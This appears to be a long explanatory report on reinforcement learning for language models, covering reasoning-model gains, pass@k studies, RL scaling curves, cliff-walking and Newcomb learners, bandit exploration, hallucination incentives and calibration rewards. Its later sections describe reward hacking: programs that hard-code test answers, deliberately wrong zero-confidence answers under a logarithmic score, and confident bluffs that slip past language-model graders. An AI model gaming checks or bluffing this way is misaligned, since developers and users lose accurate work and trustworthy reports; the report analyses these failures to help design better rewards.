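In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express this gain as a compute-equivalent gain. They treated OpenAI's o1 as a version of GPT-4o with reasoning training, and estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o.

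On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Across GPQA and two mathematics tests, it was on the order of 10. A second comparison, between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave gains between 1 and 100, again centred on about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, so the gain on these tests was very large for the compute it took.

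Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more expensive to use than its predecessor. It wrote two to three times as many tokens even in its ordinary mode, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so someone using extended thinking may pay for 20 to 60 times as many tokens per question. Ho and Berg attribute the gain about equally to the training and to the longer thinking, which means roughly threefold from each if the total is tenfold. Like search in Hex, longer thinking adds a cost at every use, while a developer pays for pre-training once.

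The estimate has other weaknesses. Outsiders don't know for certain which model o1 was built from, or whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The fitted curve also doesn't account for improvements in pre-training between the GPT models, which could make the estimate too low. Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That is reasonable if the transformer brought a gain of about 7-fold, as Ho and Besiroglu estimated, but not if it brought the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2023 budgets.

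Byrnes doubts that "efficiency" describes such training. One could object that a small model with it matches a larger one without it, and that the ratio of their compute is an efficiency gain like any other. Ho and Berg's method depends on that ratio, but they acknowledge that when the gain is very large, the equivalent pre-training run would be impossible because there isn't enough text in the world. The tenfold figure is most meaningful on tests where a somewhat larger GPT-4o could have reached the same score, and it means little for problems that no amount of pre-training on available text would have solved.

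The benefits also vary by task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while scores on most rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning barely helped models guess where a photograph was taken or write engaging fiction. It helped most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures weighted towards those two subjects, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration.

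Epoch AI's general capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The training method doesn't explain all of the difference. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the last model without reasoning to set a record among such models, and the leading developers then put most of their effort into reasoning models.

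### New ability or more reliable ability

A model whose score rises from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

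To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose training makes the model much better at problem A but causes it to abandon the only approach that ever worked on problem B.

| | Success per attempt, A | Success per attempt, B | Average solved, 1 attempt | Average solved, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, of up to 32 billion parameters, to versions further trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version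 when both had 128 attempts. Results were similar for code and for problems with images.

During a single training run, the share of training problems that the model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved in 256 attempts steadily fell. Results varied little across six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. With each, the trained model's score in one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score in 256 attempts.

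A model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too few problems to prove much. The coding results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

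"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. One piece of its evidence is weak because it covers only two problems. On those, the base model assigned the trained model's answers a high probability, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. The comparison of how many problems the models solve when given many attempts covers far more models and tasks. In that comparison, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at every number of attempts, so the test can detect new ability that a model acquires from outside.

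Those who hold the opposite view say these runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. Yue and colleagues had explicitly left open whether more training would have this effect.

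Training for longer doesn't always improve a model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which follows the same approach, describes one run whose score on competitive programming suddenly collapsed when the researchers let it continue. Other runs stopped improving while the model drifted rapidly from its reference copy. Resetting the reference copy and the optimiser's stored values let progress resume. A run may therefore level off because of a fault in the method rather than a limit of the base model. But ProRL combined long training with varied tasks and a small model, so it doesn't show which of these mattered, or whether a large model would gain as much.

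In 2026, researchers have turned to the question of when new abilities appear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practising the simpler tasks that make up a complex problem can teach a model to solve it, even if the model never solved it before. The paper draws on experiments with artificial puzzles, which let researchers separate basic skills from their combinations. In these experiments, success over many attempts rose after training.

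Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 12% of the time. Training would then have made it able to solve a problem that no realistic number of attempts would have solved before, even though the base model could already do every step.

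Other researchers try to help the model get its first correct answer. *CoScale-RL* (2026) sorts problems into solvable and unsolvable. For the unsolvable ones, it first fine-tunes the model on worked solutions, then applies reinforcement learning once the model gets some answers right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding of Yue and colleagues for standard training and attributes it to the all-wrong groups, because the problems that most require new reasoning produce no signal. It proposes adding outside structure to make the reward informative, and says that this can take a model beyond its base. However, if the structure includes worked solutions, some of the new ability comes from the data, as it does in distillation.

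Evidence for the sceptical side has grown too. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, from October 2026, cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that starting a base model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. If one word can do that, much of the training must teach the model to begin its answer the right way. The paper also cites work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use skills they already have. It describes the overall question as still open.

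The evidence from typical training runs favours the sceptics. Reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable, and sometimes rare skills were lost. The evidence that it can add new abilities comes mostly from small models, artificial puzzles and training with added help, so it shows that this is possible but not how much it happens in the largest systems. Published comparisons don't include those systems, whose developers rarely release the base model.

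Reliability also matters more than the comparison at 256 attempts suggests. To benefit from a base model that solves a problem once in 256 tries, a user has to pay for all 256 answers and recognise the correct one. This may be practical where a program can check the answers, as with code that has good tests. For most other questions, the user needs the first answer to be right, so a model that goes from solving a problem 1% of the time to 80% gives the user an ability they didn't have access to before.

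### How returns grow with more reinforcement learning

Early reasoning models used little compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Developers then quickly increased the compute used for reinforcement learning, by more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

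To find out what such increases achieve, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training experiments. They measured the share of problems solved on 1,000 questions held back from the training set, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, *A* is the ceiling the run approaches, and *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and an exponent of 2 (close to the value for their best method), reaches 40% at *C*_mid, 52% with twice that compute, 57.6% with four times and 59.4% with eight times. After the first, each of these doublings adds less than half as much as the one before.

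Developers want to know the ceiling before paying for the whole run. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

Training methods differed in their performance ceilings as well as their speed. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. It reduced small rounding differences between the program that generates answers and the program that trains the model, which had been distorting the updates. A different loss function also raised the ceiling a lot. Most other choices mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. When the researchers combined the best choices into one method and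 removed them one at a time, the ceiling barely changed, so the improvements overlap, as do those from the transformer's components.

Allowing longer chains of thought slowed early progress but improved the final result, and so did using larger batches of questions. Short trials would therefore mislead a laboratory about these choices, as they could have with the transformer. Model size also mattered, as the larger model passed the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

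All these curves show performance on the same kind of problems as those used in training. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose, but Khatri and colleagues did not set out to measure how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether most developers would ever see the ceiling. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fit the observed part of the runs almost perfectly, but for much larger runs the S-shaped curve flattens out while the simpler law keeps rising (though the score can't pass 100%). Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and those in coding and planning were less accurate. A developer therefore can't work out how close the ceiling is from a good fit to a short run.

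The balance between pre-training and reinforcement learning is also unsettled. Earlier work mostly studied the two stages separately, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which varies both and fits a scaling law for how the amount of pre-training changes the learning curve during reinforcement learning. GPT-5 is a prominent case in favour of using more compute in the later stage. According to Epoch AI, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and GPT-4.5 about 138, although better data and other changes in the intervening months probably contributed.

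Reinforcement learning produced rapid progress partly because it started with so little compute that developers could scale it up quickly. If a developer starts with reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase brings it to 37.5% and raises total training compute by only about a third. A second tenfold increase brings it to 375% and more than triples the total. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the developer's whole training budget.

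## How training rules and rewards shape a system's choices

More reinforcement learning makes a model better at earning reward, but two systems trained on the same reward can still make different choices. One possible cause is the update rule, the part of a learning algorithm that turns each experience into a change in behaviour. Its effect is hard to isolate in a large language model because developers who change the rule often change the reward, the data or the prompt as well. In a small grid world, researchers can change the rule and keep everything else fixed.

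### Two learners beside a cliff

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes an agent that has to walk from the bottom-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right corner. The grid usually has 4 rows and 12 columns, and the ten squares between start and goal are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. On the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff (one step up, eleven right, one down), it loses 13 points. On a path along the top row, it loses 17.

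Two learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, both keep a table *Q*(*s*,*a*) that estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in square *s*. They also choose moves in the same way. With probability 90% the agent takes the move with the highest estimate, and otherwise it moves in a random direction, so that it keeps learning about the alternatives. After each move, the methods update the table as follows:

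Q-learning: *Q*(*s*,*a*) ← *Q*(*s*,*a*) + α[*r* + γ max_b *Q*(*s*′,*b*) − *Q*(*s*,*a*)]

SARSA: *Q*(*s*,*a*) ← *Q*(*s*,*a*) + α[*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′,*a*′) − *Q*(*s*,*a*)]

Here *r* is the reward for the move, *s*′ is the square the agent lands on, α is the step size and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The book *Numerical Computing with Python* uses an α of 0.5 and a γ of 1, so later rewards count in full. The rules differ in only one term, where SARSA uses the estimated value of *a*′, the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random, while Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the possible next moves, whether or not the agent makes that move.

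Suppose the agent steps down onto a square at the edge. Its table gives −10 for continuing right, −12 for going up or left, and −113 for stepping off the cliff. Q-learning moves its estimate for the step down towards −1 − 10, or −11. SARSA's target depends on what the agent does next. With 10% exploration, each of the four directions comes up at random 2.5% of the time, so the average target is

−1 + 0.925 × (−10) + 0.025 × (−12 − 12 − 113) = −13.7.

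The online tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* makes the same comparison and notes that the lower values near the cliff steer SARSA's policy away from it.

SARSA takes into account a substantial risk of falling. On the edge path, the agent makes 11 moves from squares next to the cliff, one from the start and ten along the edge. Each has a 2.5% chance of a random step over the edge. Ignoring other slips, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975^11, or about 24%. This averages 0.32 falls per completed trip, so the agent loses about 13 + 32 = 45 points on average. On the top row, it loses about 17 + 3 = 20, because only the first move is next to the cliff.

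In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning learned the path along the edge, while SARSA learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. SARSA scored better during training, although Q-learning had learned the values of the optimal policy.

Q-learning's path is right for an agent that will eventually stop exploring, since the agent then loses 13 points instead of 17. If exploration shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up on the edge path. Lecture slides by Peter Stone give the conditions under which each method's values converge to the optimal ones. For Q-learning, the agent must keep trying every move in every square, and the step sizes must shrink suitably. SARSA also needs its policy to become greedy, meaning that it always takes the move with the highest estimate.

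The two methods differ only in how they treat the agent's own random moves. If an icy floor caused the same slips, both methods would learn to keep away from the edge, because the slips would affect the rewards and squares that both rules use.

Like search, Q-learning favours overrated actions, because it takes the maximum of its value estimates. Sutton and Barto give an example in which moving right ends the game with a reward of 0, while moving left leads to a second choice among many actions. Each of those actions ends the game with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Moving right is therefore better, but Q-learning overrates moving left because it uses the value of whichever second action looks best after a few tries. Averaged over 10,000 runs, it at first went left much more often than right, and it always went left more often than the 5% minimum set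 by exploration. Double Q-learning had almost no such bias. It keeps two tables of value estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to value it. Both methods received the same rewards, so the difference in their choices came from the update rule.

### When the environment responds to the policy

Unlike a cliff, other people may change their behaviour in response to how an agent tends to act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is and treat the car the same on both, so the data favour careful driving. But once a whole fleet is known to be careful, other drivers start to cut its cars off, and some of the benefit disappears. The outcome depends on the car's policy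 as well as on what it does at a particular moment.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action. Bell and colleagues let both depend on the policy too. They call the result a Newcomblike decision process, after Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that visibly contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the person to take just that box.

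In their numerical version, *p* is the probability that the agent's policy takes only the closed box. The predictor can estimate *p*, and it puts 10 points in the closed box with probability *p*. The second box always holds 5. On average,

- taking one box pays 10*p*,
- taking both pays 10*p* + 5,
- the policy as a whole pays *p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

Taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one in any given round, whatever the value of *p*. But the best policy is to take one box every time, which yields 10 a round, while always taking both yields 5.

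Value-based learners such as Q-learning and SARSA estimate a value for each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. As long as such a learner keeps trying both options, it will estimate a higher value for taking both boxes and do so more often. The predictor then fills the closed box less often, and both estimates fall, but the gap between them stays at 5. The learner ends up with half of what it could have earned.

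A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no other action would do better than the actions it takes. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that it becomes greedy in the limit and its estimates become accurate. If another action were better under the final policy, its estimates would show that action's higher value and the learner would switch to it. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can't converge to the best policy, which is to take one.

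The theorem predicts how some learning algorithms behave, but it doesn't settle whether a rational choice must be ratifiable, which philosophers dispute. A learner that instead assigns values to whole policies would compare 10 with 5 and take one box. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the best policy they consider. A learner that stops exploring early might also keep taking one box, because it would have taken both too rarely to correct a low estimate of that choice's value.

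Which policies a learner can settle on also depends on how it turns its value estimates into choices. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes there. The agent gets a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for meeting Death, so the best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this policy is ratifiable. But the exploration rule from the cliff example can't settle on it, because it gives one action nearly all the probability. A softmax learner can divide its choices between the cities, because its probability of picking an action rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. In simulations of a version where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

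Some learners may never settle on a strategy. Bell and colleagues tested rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 points for losing and a reward of 1 point for winning, against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities. The learners cycled between moves for longer and longer periods. The researchers believe this would continue forever but couldn't prove it.

Their theorem covers value-based learners. They leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and include the GRPO algorithm behind many reasoning models, to later research. So the theorem doesn't show that chatbots would take both boxes. Chatbots are also trained on what people have written about the puzzle, and the effect of that writing would be hard to separate from any effect of the training algorithm. A follow-up paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For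 Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), builds an agent for small policy-dependent problems that evaluates policies more directly.

### Greedy choices in language models

Language models can behave greedily even before they are trained with rewards. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with bandit problems, which isolate the choice between using the best option found so far and trying another. The prompt describes a room with 5, 10 or 20 buttons, each with an unknown average reward, and lists the model's past presses and what they earned. The model writes a short chain of thought and names the next button. Each game lasts 50 presses.

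The benchmark was an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). It adds a bonus to each button's average reward and presses the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons it has pressed less often, much as in AlphaGo Zero's search over moves. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by not always pressing the best button.

In a test of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the smallest model tried 40% of ten buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. After about ten presses, the models rarely tried a new button. Given 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models generally kept pressing the best button they had found, so a better one could remain untried for the whole game.

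The smallest model also tended to copy. When one button appeared many times in its history, it chose that button again up to 96% of the time, even if the reward was low, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from supervised pre-training, which rewards continuing a pattern, and note similar copying in agents trained to imitate demonstrations. That is plausible, but the 27-billion-parameter model also learned by predicting text and mostly avoided the problem, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation.

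A model might explore too little because it doesn't know how to explore well. To test this, the researchers had the largest model write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When its calculation was correct, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the one UCB recommended 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. The chess network showed a similar gap when its middle layers found a winning move but its last layers chose a safer one, though this model had also written out the right answer.

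They then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. The models generated their own chains of thought, earned the rewards of the buttons they pressed, and lost 5 points if their output didn't name a valid button. Training credited each press with all the reward that followed it in the game. Pressing an untried button may earn little immediately but lead to better presses later, so crediting only the immediate reward would have given the models no reason to explore.

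The share of buttons the smallest model tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it had risen by 12 percentage points. Regret was lower for both models. When one button appeared up to ten times in a row at the end of the history, the smallest model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. With longer runs of repetition, it still had a strong tendency to copy.

The same method worked in noughts and crosses. The smallest model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. Against a strong opponent that used tree search, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing, but only when its prompt listed the legal moves.

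The models in these experiments are small and date from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues only expect their findings to extend to larger ones. Games of 50 presses are also too short for a fair test with 20 buttons, because the value of exploring depends on how much time is left to benefit from it. UCB starts by trying every button, which uses 20 of the 50 presses, and the two larger models had lower regret than UCB in that setting.

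### Why guessing pays

A bandit model loses reward if it doesn't explore, while a language model can gain reward by stating guesses as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pre-training is part of the reason language models make false statements. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it can only answer correctly if it has learned that particular fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits the distribution of its training text well will produce some false statements, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, for example, their result predicts errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. A program could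 avoid such errors by answering from a fixed list of facts and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it wouldn't match the distribution of real text, which is the goal of pre-training.

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training, which could teach a model to admit uncertainty, often teaches it to guess instead because of how developers score answers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 20% confident then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Abstaining never scores better on average, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

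They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model is right with probability *p*, a guess earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (their paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). The model that is 20% confident now expects 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or +0.2, and should answer.

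Some school exams already work this way, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Stating the threshold matters because different uses call for different levels of caution. If the instructions omit it, small penalties will favor models that answer often, and large penalties will favor models that abstain often.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" partial credit, though possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing false claims. A separate test of truthfulness would therefore have little influence on a developer who wants to lead the main rankings.

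OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher. But if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

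That comparison shows how much the scoring method can matter, but not why the models behave differently, since they differ in many ways besides their rewards. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala calls the research he co-authored "entirely theoretical". A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The mathematics establishes what a model that maximises its score should do. Whether benchmark scores drive hallucination in commercial models depends on how strongly developers train and select models for those scores, and outsiders can't observe much of that.

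In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score is the training signal, so it shapes the model's choices directly. If a model gives eight answers to a question, and one is a lucky guess, six are wrong and one is "I don't know", GRPO makes the guess more likely and treats "I don't know" the same as the wrong answers.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the training reward directly. Their model gives an answer and a number *q* between 0 and 1, its confidence that the answer is right. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

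*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts. A wrong answer earns a reward of −1 if the model states full confidence in it and 0 if it states none. A right answer stated with full confidence earns 1.

If an answer has a 20% chance of being right and the model claims certainty, its average reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6. If the model states 20% instead, a right answer earns 1 − 0.64 and a wrong one loses 0.04, so the average is 0.2 × 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.04. No other stated confidence *q* gives a higher average. In general, a model that states the true probability *p* that its answer is right earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so the reward encourages both accuracy and honest confidence.

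Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using a modified form of GRPO. One set of questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the right level of confidence varied. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers.

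With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. These add up to 1, as they would if the model always claimed to be certain. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

The benefit partly carried over to other subjects. On six sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on, its average calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.21 after training with the new reward, which is still large. On unfamiliar subjects, the model could also assign high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be right.

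The model gives its best guess each time, even when it states only 20% confidence. A user or a program has to decide what to do with that number. One option is to collect several answers and take a vote weighted by confidence, which gave higher accuracy than an unweighted vote.

### Scoring well without doing the task

In reward hacking, a system finds a way to pass the check used in training without doing the task the check is meant to measure. For example, a developer might ask for a program that sorts lists and test it on ten lists. A program that stores the ten sorted lists and prints the right one would pass. If the tests alone set the reward, training reinforces writing this program as much as writing one that can sort any list.

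A lucky guess is a milder case, because the user does sometimes get a right answer. Damani and colleagues describe a reward under which the user could get nothing. Suppose the logarithmic score, another well-established way to grade forecasts, replaced the Brier score. The average reward for an honest answer would then be

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Under this rule, a model that gives an answer with a 20% chance of being right, and honestly states that confidence, has an expected reward of −0.30. If it instead writes something certain to be wrong and states a confidence of zero, its reward is 0, because it gets no point for correctness but also no penalty for its forecast. The deliberately wrong answer therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the attempt is less than about 65% likely to be right.

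Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score can therefore encourage wrong answers, even though it rewards honest forecasts just as the Brier score does. Adding the Brier score to the point for correctness avoids the problem because an honest attempt then earns *p*², which is never less than the 0 available for a deliberately wrong answer. They see a similar risk in earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone, since a model could collect the full reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

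A learning algorithm that found this behaviour would be working properly, since the behaviour earns a higher reward. A developer who watched only the reward would see it rise from −0.30 to 0 and might think training was going well. Measuring accuracy separately would reveal the problem. This is easy when the developer has the right answers, but much harder when the check is the only available measure of the task.

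More training can make the problem worse, because it gives the model more chances to find a flaw in the check and then reinforces answers that exploit it. For this reason, DeepSeek used its preference reward only briefly. The risk is probably greatest on tasks the model can't solve legitimately. If only one of 16 answers earns a reward, and it does so by exploiting the check, GRPO has no other answer to reinforce and gives that one an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible for a group of that size.

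A faulty grader can also reward bluffing. Kalai and colleagues note that some benchmarks use language models to grade answers, and these graders may occasionally mark a confident bluff as correct. If a grader accepted 5% of bluffs, a model that couldn't answer a question would average 0.05 points by bluffing and 0 by abstaining. A 3-point penalty for each detected error would lower the average score for bluffing to 0.05 − 0.95 × 3, or −2.8. Even an imperfect grader can therefore discourage bluffing if the penalty for wrong answers is large enough.

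### Separating the causes

Besides changing the reward, Damani and colleagues prompted their model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. This prompt alone could have improved calibration, so they tested both trained models with and without it. The table shows the calibration errors, with the average for the other subjects in brackets.

| Training reward | Without the analysis prompt | With the analysis prompt |
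|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.37 (0.46) | 0.34 (0.39) |
| With the confidence term | 0.09 (0.26) | 0.03 (0.21) |

The reward made a much larger difference than the prompt. The comparison doesn't fully separate their effects, because even when the test prompt left out the analysis, the model with the new reward had practised it during training. That model had also practised stating its confidence, while the ordinary model was asked to do this only when tested.

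Training data also affected the results of the mathematics experiment, separately from the reward. Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before starting reinforcement learning with the same reward. Its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The researchers suspect the model forgot some of its earlier knowledge while learning from the examples.

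Greedy behaviour depended most on the information available to the model. When Schmied and colleagues had every button tried once at the start, the largest Gemma model nearly matched UCB without any change to its parameters. It could choose well among options it had information about, but didn't gather enough information by itself. The models also explored more when they wrote a chain of thought. Without one, all three tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons.

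Changing the reward also helped. With an extra point for each button it hadn't yet tried, the model explored 70% of the buttons, compared with 50% under the same training without the bonus. After fine-tuning to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB, the smallest model had about the same regret as UCB. Supervised learning on good demonstrations therefore removed most of a weakness that ordinary reinforcement learning only reduced. But the two methods learned from different data, so the result doesn't show that imitation is the better algorithm.

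The clearest evidence that the algorithm itself affects choices comes from the small problems. Q-learning and SARSA learned different paths through the same grid, with the same rewards and exploration rule, because their updates differ in one term. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that values actions and an agent that values policies make opposite choices given the same payoffs. The language-model experiments mostly compare rewards, prompts and data, or a trained model with an untrained one, so they don't isolate the algorithm's effect.

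Researchers who swapped one reinforcement learning algorithm for another in language models have found mixed results. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms and found little difference in which problems a model could solve, while Khatri and colleagues found that some loss functions let models reach a higher level before they stopped improving. Both studies measured how many problems the models solved, and that number can stay the same even if a model becomes more or less willing to explore, guess or take risks. A closer counterpart to the cliff experiment would be to train two copies of the same model on the same bandit games, crediting each button press with all later rewards for one copy and with only the immediate reward for the other, and then compare how many buttons each copy tries.

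## Whether AGI needs algorithms that do not yet exist

Critics of current methods mainly object that models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, and that they stop learning after release. Whether either weakness stands in the way of AGI depends partly on the definition. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suggests defining AGI as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which an inefficient learner might manage with enough data. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, a system that needs a thousand times more practice than a person isn't AGI, even if it can do every job.

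### How much data people and models need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares the data that people and models learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times.

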